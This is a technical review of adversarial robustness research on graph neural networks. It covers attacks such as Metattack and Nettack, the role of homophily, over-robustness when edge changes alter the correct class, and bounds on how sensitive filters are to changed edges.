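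The design also helped in most cases in which Metattack changed 20 per cent of the edges before training. On Cora, accuracy fell to 32 per cent for the GCN, 55 for GraphSAGE and 75 for CPGNN. On Citeseer, however, GPR-GNN fell to 35 per cent, while the GCN fell only to 49. When the attack changed the same edges after training, most models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy.

Some of the earlier success of low-rank defences also seems to have come from each node's own data. A widely used version of GCN-SVD adds self-loops (edges from each node to itself) after the low-rank approximation, which gives a node's own data much more weight. With a rank of 5 on Citeseer, this version classified 60 per cent of Nettack's targets correctly, against 33 per cent when self-loops were added before the approximation. The main table uses the weaker version, which adds self-loops first. Adding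 them afterwards and using the best rank shrinks GraphSAGE-SVD's lead over GCN-SVD on Cora from 18 points to 4.

### Guarantees and later tests

Zhu and colleagues also calculated robustness certificates, which guarantee that no attack up to a certain size can change a prediction. They used randomised smoothing, in which the model classifies many randomly perturbed copies of the graph and the most common answer becomes the prediction. The perturbations added each missing edge with probability 0.001 and removed each existing edge with probability 0.4. The guarantees hold with 99 per cent probability and apply to the smoothed model rather than the original.

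| Model on Cora | Additions covered, average | Deletions covered, average | Accumulated certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.06 | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| GAT | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.61 |
| CPGNN | 0.14 | 2.24 | 1.87 |
| H2GCN | 0.46 | 3.90 | 3.96 |
| APPNP | 1.86 | 8.52 | 10.11 |

The last column gives the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee, summed over all combinations of edge additions and deletions. All the models that keep a node's own data separate from its neighbors' data score higher than the GCN and GAT, but for most of them, a typical prediction isn't guaranteed to withstand even one added edge. CPGNN did best against Metattack on Cora but has the weakest guarantees of the models with this design.

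Later tests give a less consistent picture. In *EvenNet*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2022) also poisoned Cora with a 20 per cent budget. H2GCN was more accurate than the GCN under Metattack (72 per cent against 64) but less accurate under another attack, MinMax (67 per cent against 69). GPR-GNN, among the weakest designs in the earlier study, was the most accurate of the existing models under Metattack, at 76 per cent. The GCN was twice as accurate as in the earlier study, so the perturbations probably differed in strength.

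Lei and colleagues attribute much of the damage from attacks to a difference in homophily between the training and test parts of the graph. After Metattack, homophily in Cora was 0.42 in the training part and 0.70 in the test part, so a model learned a pattern in the first that did not hold in the second. Their model, EvenNet, uses only information from nodes an even number of steps away. With two classes and homophily h, a two-step path ends in the starting class with probability h² + (1 − h)², which is 0.68 whether h is 0.8 or 0.2. EvenNet reached 78 per cent accuracy on Cora under both Metattack and MinMax. The protection is incomplete, because MinMax also created a large difference in two-step homophily.

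A more serious problem is that Nettack and Metattack were not designed to target the defences. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) designed attacks for seven specific defences and found them about 40 per cent less robust on average than under standard attacks. Changing 2 per cent of the edges in Cora-ML reduced the low-rank GCN's accuracy to below 24 per cent. They did not test H2GCN, GraphSAGE or their low-rank versions, so the high scores of those low-rank versions have still not been tested against attacks designed for them.

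The best attacks also differed between models. Connecting targets to high-degree nodes worked well against the low-rank GCN, and deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard. Nettack's tendency to add edges to low-degree nodes therefore comes partly from the GCN it uses as a surrogate.

### Benefits and costs of relying on homophily

Homophily has two opposing effects on robustness. For a fixed averaging model, it increases the number of cross-class edges an attacker must add to flip a node's prediction. With two classes and ten neighbours, the attacker needs 12 such edges if all the neighbours share the node's class, 8 if eight do, and 4 if six do.

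But high homophily also encourages a model to rely on a node's neighbours. On Cora, an MLP, which ignores edges, classified 64 per cent of Nettack's targets correctly. A GCN, which uses edges, classified 83 per cent correctly before the attack and 18 per cent after it. Reliance on neighbours may help explain Colakoglu's finding that added edges changed outputs more on more assortative graphs. Where edges help to define a node's class, an attacker who can change as many edges as the target has may also change its true class.

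A model that still relies on neighbouring nodes remains vulnerable when homophily is low. On FB100, the GCN was no more accurate than the MLP before the attack, yet it misclassified every target afterwards. Some defended models are much more robust. Ngo and colleagues report that, with one edge, five attacks misled one such model, GRAND, on at most 11 per cent of targets in Squirrel and 3 per cent in Chameleon.

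Mujkanovic and colleagues found that, among the defences they tested on Cora-ML, those with higher accuracy on the clean graph also tended to resist attacks better, so a model does not have to give up accuracy to become more robust. A model can benefit from homophily without giving every neighbour the same influence, for instance by keeping each node's own data separate from its neighbours' data or by limiting the effect of outliers.

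### Estimating homophily from a few labels

Calculating h exactly requires the class of every node, which is what the model is supposed to predict. With few labels, one can estimate h only from the edges whose two ends are both labelled. If a random 10 per cent of nodes have labels, these are about 1 per cent of the edges. The table gives the resulting uncertainty in the estimate of h, assuming these edges are independent.

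| Graph | Edges | Usable edges | True homophily | Approximate 95% range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 5,069 | 51 | 0.80 | 0.69–0.91 |
| Citeseer | 3,668 | 37 | 0.74 | 0.59–0.88 |
| FB100 | 78,733 | 787 | 0.53 | 0.50–0.57 |
| Snap | 12,103 | 121 | 0.13 | 0.07–0.19 |

This is enough to recognise Cora as homophilous, but it barely distinguishes FB100 from a graph whose edges are unrelated to the classes. With labels on 5 per cent of nodes, Cora would have about 13 usable edges. The real uncertainty is larger because edges that share a node are not independent.

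A classifier trained on node data alone could supply the missing labels, but its errors bias the homophily estimate towards chance level. With two equal classes, 80 per cent accuracy and independent errors, a true homophily of 0.80 would appear as 0.61. One can correct for this if the error rate is known and the errors are independent, but linked nodes may have similar data and therefore similar errors.

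An estimate of homophily for the whole graph is also of little use for individual nodes. When 10 per cent of nodes have labels, a node with three neighbours has a 73 per cent chance that none of them is labelled. And if an attacker has already changed the graph, the labelled part may be unrepresentative. After Metattack on Cora, an estimate from the labelled part would be near 0.42, while homophily in the test part was still 0.70.

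## When a changed edge changes the right answer

Studies of attacks usually assume that changing a few edges does not change the target node's true class, so they count every changed prediction as an error. A person can check this assumption for an image by looking at it, but not for a node in a large graph that has gained three new neighbours. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* using generated graphs, where one can calculate each node's most probable class before and after a perturbation.

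### Adversarial examples and over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues compare the model with a reference classifier, whose answer they treat as the correct class. They call a change in that answer a semantic change. A node that the model classifies correctly on the clean graph then has four possible outcomes.

| | Correct class stays the same | Correct class switches |
|---|---|---|
| Model keeps its prediction | Robust | Over-robust |
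| Model changes its prediction | Adversarial example | Justified change (with two classes) |

A conventional test compares predictions with the labels recorded before the attack. If the attack changes the correct label, the test treats a model that keeps its old prediction as correct, although this is over-robustness, and treats a model that switches to the new label as wrong.

### The most probable class in a CSBM

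The reference classifier comes from the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), the random-graph model that generated the data. Gosch and colleagues used two equally likely classes, with an edge probability of p = 0.63 per cent between nodes of the same class and q = 0.15 per cent between nodes of different classes. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, each node has on average about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, as in Cora.

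The features of each class follow a bell curve around the class's centre, and the two centres are K standard deviations apart. At K = 0.1 the features are nearly useless, and at K = 5 they identify the class almost perfectly.

Given these settings and the classes of all other nodes, we can calculate which class is more probable for a new node. Choosing that class gives the lowest possible error rate, so this rule is called the Bayes optimal classifier. It adds up the evidence as log-likelihood ratios, each of which is the logarithm of an observation's probability under one class divided by its probability under the other.

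An edge to a node of class A is p/q = 4.2 times as probable if the new node is also in class A. Adding the edge also removes the slight evidence that its absence provided, so the full effect is

ln [ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ] = 1.44

For the features, let t be the node's position on the line through the two centres, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint towards its own class. The log-likelihood ratio is half the difference between the squared distances to the two centres:

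[(t + K/2)² − (t − K/2)²] / 2 = Kt

If the node has s neighbours of its own class and o of the other, and the rest of the graph has equally many nodes in each class, the total evidence for its own class is

Kt + 1.44 (s − o)

The most probable class switches when this total becomes negative. Adding an edge to the other class or deleting an edge within the class lowers the total by 1.44. Gosch and colleagues prove that these are the most efficient changes.

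The table applies the formula to nodes at the centre of their class with K = 1.5, where the features contribute 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.13.

| Degree | Neighbours of own class | Neighbours of other class | Evidence from edges | Total | Changes that switch the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.44 | 2.56 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4.32 | 5.44 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 8.64 | 9.76 | 7 |
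| 20 | 16 | 4 | 17.28 | 18.40 | 13 |

At the degree-1 node, the probability of the original class falls from 93 per cent to 75 per cent after one cross-class edge is added and to 42 per cent after two. It takes fewer edge changes to change the right answer for a low-degree node because its existing edges provide less evidence to outweigh. If the share of own-class neighbours is the same at every degree, s − o grows in proportion to degree, and so does the number of changes needed. Gosch and colleagues also found a linear relationship in their simulations.

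### How often the correct class switches

For each of eight values of K, Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs of 1,000 nodes and added 1,000 test nodes to each, one at a time. They then connected each test node to nodes of the other class. The table gives the share of test nodes whose most probable class switched.

| Edges added | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
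| 1 | 11% | 9% | 4% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 31% | 26% | 14% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 73% | 67% | 47% | 26% | 3% |
| As many as the node's degree | 60% | 55% | 40% | 22% | 3% |
| Degree plus two | 100% | 99% | 81% | 52% | 9% |
| *Best accuracy from features alone* | *59%* | *68%* | *83%* | *93%* | *99%* |

The formula explains the jump between the two degree-based budgets. Adding as many cross-class edges as the node's degree changes s − o to −2o. If the node started with no neighbours of the other class, its edges now balance and the right answer depends only on the features. Adding two more cross-class edges always gives the other class a majority of at least two, which only strong features can outweigh.

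Researchers have often used budgets of this size. Entezari and colleagues let Nettack make as many changes as the target's degree plus two, and Zhu and colleagues let it make as many as the target's degree. If their graphs resembled a CSBM with moderately informative features, many of their successful attacks would have changed the correct class as well as the prediction.

### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

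Gosch and colleagues then trained six types of GNN and an MLP on the generated graphs. After training, they attacked the models with six methods. One method, ℓ2-weak, connects the target node to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. It is deliberately weak, because it is meant to change the node's correct class without changing the model's prediction.

For each node, they counted how many changes the prediction withstands and divided by the node's degree, then averaged over the nodes. They did the same counting only changes that leave the correct class intact. The over-robust share is the difference between the two averages, divided by the first. Suppose a model keeps its prediction at the degree-5 node in the example through five cross-class additions, but the correct class stays the same only through the first three. Then two-fifths of the measured robustness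 is over-robustness.

They also tested label propagation, which spreads the known classes of training nodes along the edges. It can work alone or start from a GNN's predictions for the unlabelled nodes. The table gives results at K = 0.5, with a budget equal to the target's degree. Arrows show the effect of adding label propagation. The GR-BCD attack uses the gradients of the attacked model itself instead of a surrogate's.

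| Model | Accuracy | Over-robust share, ℓ2-weak | Over-robust share, Nettack | Over-robust share, GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72 → 86% | 30 → 21% | 11 → 4% | 8 → 2% |
| APPNP | 77 → 86% | 30 → 22% | 10 → 6% | 13 → 7% |
| GAT | 78 → 87% | 29 → 21% | 15 → 7% | 9 → 4% |
| GraphSAGE | 71 → 86% | 32 → 21% | 18 → 7% | – |
| MLP | 57 → 89% | 36 → 15% | 26 → 7% | – |
| Label propagation alone | 89% | 14% | 5% | – |

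The MLP never changes its prediction when edges change, so under ℓ2-weak its 36 per cent is the highest share any model could have. The GNNs come close to it. Stronger attacks find less over-robustness because they usually flip the prediction before the correct class switches. The shares also fall as the features become more informative, and at K = 3 the GCN's share under ℓ2-weak is only 5 per cent.

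Part of the over-robustness comes from missing information. The reference classifier uses the true classes of a node's neighbours, while a GNN receives only their features, which reveal little about class at K = 0.5. A GNN therefore can't easily detect whether a new neighbour belongs to the other class. The missing information also explains why the GNNs are much less accurate than the Bayes optimal classifier, which reaches 90 per cent, and why adding the known labels improves both measures.

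Gosch and colleagues' results show that label propagation slightly reduces accuracy where features are informative, although they state that it does not. The GCN's accuracy falls from 94.0 to 93.2 per cent at K = 3 and from 96.0 to 94.7 per cent at K = 5.

Over-robustness can also distort comparisons between models. Under DICE, which here adds random cross-class edges, label propagation appears to be the least robust by the conventional measure. After correction for semantic change, it is the most robust at K = 0.5 and below. Under Nettack and GR-BCD, the correction hardly changes the ranking, which is another reason to test models with strong attacks.

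The paper also proves that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when robustness is defined this way. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the Bayes optimal classifier has the lowest error rate and, as the reference, has no adversarial or over-robust examples. But a classifier can have no such examples and still be inaccurate. One that always gives the opposite answer to the reference has none either, since both definitions require a correct prediction on the clean graph.

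### Evidence from real graphs

Nobody knows how many edge changes it takes to change the right answer in real graphs, so Gosch and colleagues could measure only how many added edges a prediction withstands. They tested this on Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer, Pubmed and ogbn-arxiv. For each target node, they picked another class and connected the target to the nodes of that class most similar to it, until the prediction changed or they had added 128 edges.

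On Cora-ML, the GCN's prediction for the median degree-1 node stayed the same after more than ten edges were added. In the CSBM example, adding two edges was enough to change which class was correct. Label propagation's predictions generally changed after fewer than half as many added edges as the GCN's, although it was only slightly less accurate (84 against 87 per cent on Cora-ML). Combining the GCN with label propagation made its predictions easier to change and left accuracy almost unchanged.

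Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust. The results are consistent with this but do not establish it, because the words in a paper may identify its subject well enough that ten misleading citations should not change the answer. The experiment's design also raises the measured resistance, because the new neighbours resemble the target and many of the reported results are for whichever class took the most edges to reach.

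GCNs can also be fragile. Chen and colleagues could flip most of a GCN's predictions on Cora with a single edge, but they searched for the most harmful neighbour, while Gosch and colleagues chose neighbours similar to the node. A GCN can therefore react too strongly to some new edges and too weakly to others at the same node.

### What this means for comparisons by degree

The same number of edge changes is more likely to change the correct class of a low-degree node. In the CSBM example, two cross-class edges change the correct class of the degree-1 node but not of the degree-10 node, so the Bayes optimal classifier would change its prediction only for the degree-1 node. A benchmark that counts every changed prediction as an error would therefore make even this classifier look less robust at low-degree nodes.

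This objection applies to the fixed budgets of Ngo and colleagues, who count any flipped prediction as a successful attack. If an attacker uses the largest of these budgets to add five cross-class edges, the correct class in the example changes for every node with at most four more neighbours in its own class than in the other. That includes the nodes of degree 1, 2 and 5 in the table, but not those of degree 10 or 20. The high misclassification rates at low degree may therefore include some predictions that were right to change.

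The objection is much weaker for attacks that change only one edge. Even at K = 0.1, changing one edge switched the correct class of only 14 per cent of nodes in the CSBM graphs. If Cora is at all similar, most of the single-edge flips that Chen and colleagues found were real errors.

Making the budget proportional to degree helps only if the proportion is small enough. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) propose limiting changes at each node to half its degree, rounded down, or a quarter on ogbn-arxiv. They point out that a limit on the total number of changes alone is too loose. On Cora-ML, 5 per cent of the edges is hundreds of changes and most nodes have a degree below three, so an attacker can replace many nodes' entire neighbourhoods.

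A GCN had an accuracy of 82.5 per cent on the clean version of Cora-ML. When an attacker could change 25 per cent of the edges, the GCN's accuracy fell to 38.0 per cent without the local limit and to 48.5 per cent with it. Most of the loss remained even when the attacker could change no more than half of any node's edges. If changes within that limit preserve the correct class, most of the loss comes from the GCN's mistakes rather than from changes in the right answer.

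Whether they preserve it depends on homophily. In a two-class graph where a share h of each node's neighbours belong to its own class, s − o is (2h − 1) times the degree. Without useful features, the correct class switches after about that many changes. At h = 0.81, this is 0.62 times the degree, which is above the proposed limit, but at h = 0.7 it is 0.4 times the degree, which is below the limit. The limit also prevents any change to the edges of degree-1 nodes, so a test that uses it provides little evidence about direct attacks on them.

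The budget also affects what a model learns from adversarial training. In a small social network of karate club members, a model trained without local limits learned to ignore the edges almost completely, while a model trained with local limits became robust but still used the edges.

### Limits of the argument

All the measured shares of over-robustness depend on the CSBM, which treats edges as independent once the classes are known. In real graphs with many triangles, several edges to one tightly connected group may provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated edges. This could move the switching point in either direction, depending on whether the original neighbours or the new ones are more tightly connected. The CSBM also lacks the very unequal degrees of many real graphs, but Gosch and colleagues found similar levels of over-robustness when they repeated the test with a generator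 that produces such degrees.

A more basic limit is that the reference classifier treats every edge as genuine. In the CSBM, a node receives its class before its edges, so an attacker who adds false edges changes the evidence about the class but not the class itself. A false citation in a database, for example, does not change what a paper is about, so a model is right to keep its original prediction. Gosch and colleagues instead consider an attacker who takes over a social media account and tries to stay undetected. The new connections then reflect a real change, and a model that ignores them misses it. Over-robustness is therefore a fault only when the changed edges come from real changes in the world rather than errors in the data.

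Later studies have tried to build the unchanged-class assumption into attacks or to avoid fixed budgets:

- *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) measures the smallest number of changes that flips each node's prediction. This locates the model's switching point, but not that of the correct class.
- *AHSG* (2024) adds a term to the attack that is meant to preserve a node's main meaning in the hidden layers of a GNN. A GNN's own representation is not an independent check on the correct class.
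- *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) moves from citation networks to tasks where the changes are easier to interpret, such as fake-news detection, and measures how far the attacks alter the meaning of the data.
- *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes a new measure of how noticeable an attack is, called HideNSeek.

An attack that is hard to notice can still change the correct class. Degree-preserving rewiring, for example, can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one. When Gosch and colleagues required Nettack to preserve the overall distribution of degrees, the over-robustness they measured hardly changed.

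## Estimating sensitivity before training

Researchers usually measure a model's sensitivity by training it, changing some edges and comparing the outputs. Zhang and colleagues showed that part of this sensitivity can be calculated without trained weights. One can calculate exactly how far the filter's output moves on average from the filter, the perturbation and how the node data vary together.

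### The expected change in a filter's output

Let E_g = g(S) − g(S_p) be the difference between the filters of the original and the perturbed graph, and let x hold one number per node. The output moves by E_g x, whose squared length is

‖E_g x‖² = xᵀE_gᵀE_g x = Σ x_i x_j (E_gᵀE_g)_ij

The sum runs over all pairs of nodes i and j. The data appear only in the products x_i x_j, so averaging over the data replaces each product with its mean, K_ij. The matrix K of these means is the second-moment matrix. The expected squared change is therefore

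Σ K_ij (E_gᵀE_g)_ij = ⟨K, E_gᵀE_g⟩

where the angle brackets mean that we multiply two matrices entry by entry and add up the results. This is an equality, not a bound, and it needs no assumption about the data beyond K. If each node has several features from the same distribution, the total is this value times the number of features.

When the data are independent between nodes, with mean 0 and variance 1, K is the identity matrix and the expected squared change is the sum of the squared entries of E_g. Changing one edge alters two entries of the adjacency matrix by 1, so this sum is 2. In the plain Laplacian it also alters two diagonal entries, which gives 4. Neither value depends on the degrees of the two nodes.

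These averages can be far below the worst case. For a random input of length 1 on a graph with n nodes, changing one edge moves the adjacency filter's output by a squared distance of 2/n on average, which is 0.0007 for a graph the size of Cora. For the worst input of length 1, the squared distance is 1. The average is only a loose guide to single inputs. Zhang and colleagues use Markov's inequality to bound how often the squared change is far above average, but this bound still allows up to one input in ten to produce ten times the expected squared change.

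The table applies the formula to two deletions in the two-triangle graph. "Class data" means that nodes in one triangle have the value 1 and nodes in the other have the value −1.

| Filter | Bridge 3–4, independent data | Edge 1–2, independent data | Bridge 3–4, class data | Edge 1–2, class data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacency matrix | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Laplacian | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| GCN matrix | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

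With independent data, deleting edge 1–2 changes the GCN filter's output about twice as much as deleting the bridge, because nodes 1 and 2 have lower degrees. With class data, deleting the bridge changes the output about ten times as much as deleting edge 1–2, because the bridge is the only edge that mixes the two values. Ranking these edges by degree alone would therefore give the wrong order for class data.

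### How degree enters

Degree affects the GCN's sensitivity to edge deletion because the GCN formula divides by degree. Suppose every node has degree d and the data are independent. Deleting an edge removes two entries of size 1/(d + 1), which contributes 2/(d + 1)² to the expected squared change. The deletion also raises the weights of some remaining edges, which adds a little more, for a total of 0.092 at degree 4 and 0.0012 at degree 40. The worst-case bounds change with degree in the same direction, but this estimate describes typical data.

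Without normalisation, a high degree can make a graph more sensitive to added edges. The filter A², for example, adds up data over all routes of two steps. If the data are independent with mean zero and unit variance, adding an edge between nodes u and v changes the output by an expected squared amount of 2(d_u + d_v) + 2, because each node now passes the other's data on to all its neighbours. That is 18 if both nodes have degree 4 and 162 if both have degree 40. The effect of well-connected nodes on sensitivity therefore depends on the filter, and one can check it before training.

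### Changed edges that share a node

Under the adjacency filter, the output at node u changes by the data of its new neighbours minus the data of those it has lost. Each changed edge u–v contributes K_uu + K_vv to the expected squared change. Two changed edges u–v and u–v′ contribute a further

2 s s′ K_vv′

where s and s′ are 1 for an added edge and −1 for a deleted one. Suppose all nodes have variance 1 and the data of v and v′ have a correlation of 0.8. Adding both edges costs 5.6, because the two new neighbours push u in the same direction. Adding one and deleting the other costs 2.4, because u has merely exchanged one neighbour for a similar one. If the changed edges have no node in common, the cost is 4.

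With a correlation of −0.8, the values 5.6 and 2.4 swap. This explains why DICE, which replaces edges within classes with edges between them, can be effective. A node that loses a neighbour of its own class and gains one of another class receives two changes in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues tested such patterns on a graph from a contextual stochastic block model. The patterns designed to reinforce each other moved the filter's output furthest for the same number of changed edges, over 100 samples of node data.

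For the Laplacian filter, let R(u,v) be the mean squared difference between the data of u and v. One changed edge costs 2R(u,v), and two changed edges at u add

s s′ [R(u,v) + R(u,v′) − R(v,v′)]

The bracket can be negative, because R is a squared distance and squared distances need not satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, if u has the value 0 and its new neighbours have the values 1 and −1, the bracket is 1 + 1 − 4 = −2. The two additions cancel at u, and their total effect is 2 instead of 4. Zhang and colleagues claim that R does satisfy the inequality, so the bracket is never negative and two additions at one node always reinforce each other. Their conclusion does hold for independent data, where two additions have a total effect of 10 if they share a node and 8 if they do not.

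When there are too few measurements to estimate K, it can be derived from a model of the data. For data that vary smoothly over the graph, Zhang and colleagues use one model in which K is the pseudoinverse L⁺ plus a noise term and a constant. Without noise, R(u,v) is then the effective resistance between u and v, so the expected change depends on the graph alone. In the two-triangle graph, the expected change is 1.3 for deleting edge 1–2, 2 for deleting the bridge and 4.7 for adding edge 1–5. The effective resistance between two nodes is never above 1 if an edge joins them, but it can be if no edge does. With smooth data and this filter, adding an edge between distant nodes can therefore change the output more than deleting any single edge can. Colakoglu's measurements on citation networks also showed larger changes from adding edges than from deleting them, although those models used other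 filters.

### Tests of the formula

Zhang and colleagues used the formula to build Prob-PGD, which searches for the set of edge changes with the largest ⟨K, E_gᵀE_g⟩. Like SPAC, it follows the gradient of its objective, but it keeps the changes with the largest final values instead of sampling. They compared Prob-PGD with random changes and with its worst-case counterpart, Wst-PGD.

They first changed 20 edges in six small graphs, four of them generated, and applied the adjacency and Laplacian filters. Prob-PGD moved the outputs furthest overall in every graph. Twenty changes are a lot for graphs this small. The Watts–Strogatz graph, for example, has only 100 edges. They also calculated K from the same data they used to measure the movement, which makes the formula exact by construction. The experiment therefore tests the search method but not how well an estimate of K carries over to new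 data.

A second experiment comes closer to estimating sensitivity before training. The researchers gave a five-layer GCN 200 sets of random weights and changed 20 edges in a graph of 100 nodes. Prob-PGD moved the vectors furthest in every layer, though its lead shrank with depth. A calculation that uses only the filter can therefore identify damaging changes for many possible sets of weights, at least when the weights are random.

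The researchers then trained models on Cora and changed 1,000 edges, equivalent to 18 per cent of its 5,429 citation links. The table shows accuracy and how far the embeddings moved, averaged over ten trained models. The GIN used here is a simplified version with one learned layer after each sum.

| Perturbation | GCN accuracy | GCN movement | GIN accuracy | GIN movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.06% | – | 74.92% | – |
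| Random | 78.30% | 93 | 71.75% | 974 |
| Wst-PGD | 78.47% | 97 | 73.76% | 16,901 |
| Prob-PGD | 77.88% | 106 | 56.67% | 43,565 |

The GCN lost 2.2 points to Prob-PGD, 0.4 more than to random changes, while GIN lost 18.3. One likely reason for the difference is that GIN does not divide by degree. The word counts on Cora are never negative, so the entries of K are zero or positive, and several additions at one node can only reinforce each other under the adjacency filter. This could lead the search to build hubs, and a second GIN layer passes each hub's large sum on to all its neighbours. The GCN's normalisation would reduce both the hub's sum and its effect on the neighbours.

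On MUTAG, Prob-PGD moved GIN's embeddings furthest, but random changes lowered accuracy more. The same reversal appears with a GIN that has three learned layers after each sum. Random changes moved its embeddings by 28 and lowered accuracy from 82 to 71 per cent, while Prob-PGD moved them by 93 and lowered accuracy to 77 per cent. The MUTAG results for the simplified GIN and for a version with two learned layers are identical down to the standard deviations, so one set is probably a copy of the other. The budget was also larger than the main text suggests. The appendix defines it as 5 per cent of n², which allows 16 changes in a molecule of 18 atoms, nearly the number of bonds in such a molecule.

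Prob-PGD led in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and model, but how far the other two methods moved the embeddings was a poor guide to which did more harm. In all six combinations on MUTAG and Cora, whichever of random changes and Wst-PGD moved the embeddings further reduced accuracy less. Several of these differences are within the noise, but for GIN on Cora, Wst-PGD moved the embeddings 17 times as far as random changes did and reduced accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 3.2 for random changes. Ranking all three methods by movement gave the correct order only on ENZYMES, a dataset of protein graphs.

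All these experiments compare perturbations of the same graph or dataset. They do not test whether the formula can identify which of two graphs is more sensitive.

### What the learned weights add

In a model with several layers, the exact formula becomes an upper bound that contains the learned weights. For a GCN with L layers and f features per node, the bound on the expected squared movement is

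L × f × ‖W_1‖² × … × ‖W_L‖² × [ (L − 1) ‖E_g‖² tr(K) + ⟨K, E_gᵀE_g⟩ ]

where tr(K) is the sum of the diagonal entries of K, which measures the overall size of the data. The last term comes from the first layer, where the data have the known matrix K. The term before it comes from the later layers, whose inputs have already passed through learned weights, so the proof has to assume the worst about them.

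The paper's bound is too small because it omits a factor of L, the number of layers. The proof uses the claim that the squared length of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their squared lengths, which is false when the vectors point in similar directions. For example, suppose a perturbation joins two separate edges into a ring of four nodes. If every node has the value 1 and the model sums neighbours' values twice with weights of 1, each output rises from 1 to 4. The total squared change is 36, but the paper's bound for this filter is 32. Multiplying the bound by L is enough to repair the proof and doesn't change how the bound depends on the weights.

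For filters that can enlarge their input, the bound has another factor, C^(2L−2), where C is a limit on the filter's norm. C is 1 for a GCN, but for GIN, Zhang and colleagues set it to the highest degree in the graph. With two layers and a highest degree of 100, this factor is 10,000. The factor is known before training, but it makes the bound far less informative for GIN.

Another reason embedding movement cannot determine accuracy is that it depends on the scale of the weights. In a two-layer GCN with ReLU and no bias terms, doubling both weight matrices makes every output four times as large, so any edge change moves the embeddings four times as far. The predictions before and after the edge change stay the same, because the scores of all classes grow by the same factor. Dividing the movement by the length of the output removes this effect.

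### Starting weights and length of training

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, studied how the weights at the start of training and the number of training epochs (passes over the training data) affect robustness. Their bound for changed edges in a GCN with L layers is

ε × ‖X‖ × P × (1 + LP)

where ε limits the size of the perturbation, X is the node data and P is the product of one factor per layer. After t epochs, that factor is 2^t (‖W_0‖ + 2‖W_*‖), where W_0 is the layer's starting weight matrix and W_* is the matrix towards which training converges. The power of 2 appears because, under their assumptions, one training step can roughly double the norm of the weights.

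This bound is too loose to predict anything. After the 300 epochs in Ennadir and colleagues' experiments, 2^t is about 10⁹⁰. If training converges, the norm of the weights approaches that of W_*, while the bound keeps doubling. They note that a small learning rate makes the growth nearly linear, but that holds only while the learning rate times the number of epochs is also small. W_* is also unknown before training, so the bound could not be used as a forecast even if it were tight.

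Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer GCNs on Cora and Citeseer and attacked them with budgets of 10 to 40 per cent of the edges. As training went on, accuracy on the clean graph rose and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. The most accurate model on the clean graph was therefore not the most robust one.

Drawing the starting weights from a distribution with a higher variance also led to larger losses under attack, with gaps of 5 to 15 percentage points between settings at attack budgets such as 30 and 40 per cent. The largest reported gap, about 60 points, was in an ordinary neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits. In two defended GNNs, the effect was clear on Citeseer and on a third citation dataset, ACM, but small on Cora.

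These gaps limit how well any estimate from the graph can predict sensitivity. Each comparison used the same graph, node data and filter, so an estimate based only on these would have been identical for models whose losses differed by up to 15 points.

### Architecture and depth

Wu and colleagues compared eight architectures on four graphs, training each model on the perturbed graph. Among these, ChebNet uses polynomial filters that reach nodes several edges away in one layer, SGC is a GCN without the nonlinear functions between layers, and AirGNN adapts how much of its own data each node keeps. The table gives accuracy before and after Metattack changed 10 per cent of the edges.

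| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Amazon Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 74 → 65% | 67 → 55% | 78 → 73% | 87 → 61% |
| ChebNet | 59 → 53% | 53 → 50% | 74 → 61% | 49 → 34% |
| SGC | 72 → 60% | 67 → 55% | 79 → 80% | 92 → 69% |
| GAT | 76 → 65% | 67 → 59% | 78 → 73% | 92 → 71% |
| APPNP | 76 → 66% | 68 → 59% | 79 → 77% | 92 → 80% |
| AirGNN | 77 → 68% | 70 → 61% | 80 → 76% | 88 → 70% |
| GraphSAGE | 66 → 60% | 65 → 56% | 78 → 69% | 65 → 49% |
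| GIN | 70 → 61% | 64 → 51% | 77 → 74% | 30 → 27% |

Wu and colleagues rank the models by their accuracy after the attack, and recommend APPNP and AirGNN. Ranking by the accuracy lost gives a different order. On Cora, GraphSAGE lost the least (5.9 points), followed by ChebNet (6.6), AirGNN (8.9) and the GCN (9.0), while SGC lost the most (12.1). Someone choosing a model needs to know its accuracy after the attack, but an estimate of sensitivity should predict the drop in accuracy.

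The models' ranking also changes from graph to graph. ChebNet lost the least on Citeseer and the most on Pubmed. SGC and the GCN combine neighbours' data with the same weights, yet on Pubmed SGC gained a point and the GCN lost five. The differences were larger under Nettack. With two changes per target on Pubmed, the GCN classified 28 per cent of the targets correctly and GAT 78 per cent. Some of these differences may be noise, because GraphSAGE scored 66 per cent on the clean version of Cora in one table and 72 per cent after random changes in another.

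Mean degree is a poor predictor of sensitivity here. Seven of the eight models lost more accuracy on Amazon Photo than on any other graph, even though its mean degree is at least 31, against 3 to 5 in the citation networks, and dilution should have made it the most robust. The exception, GIN, had hardly learned the task. The budget was a percentage of the edges, which removes much of the advantage of a high degree but does not explain why the models lost the most accuracy on the densest graph.

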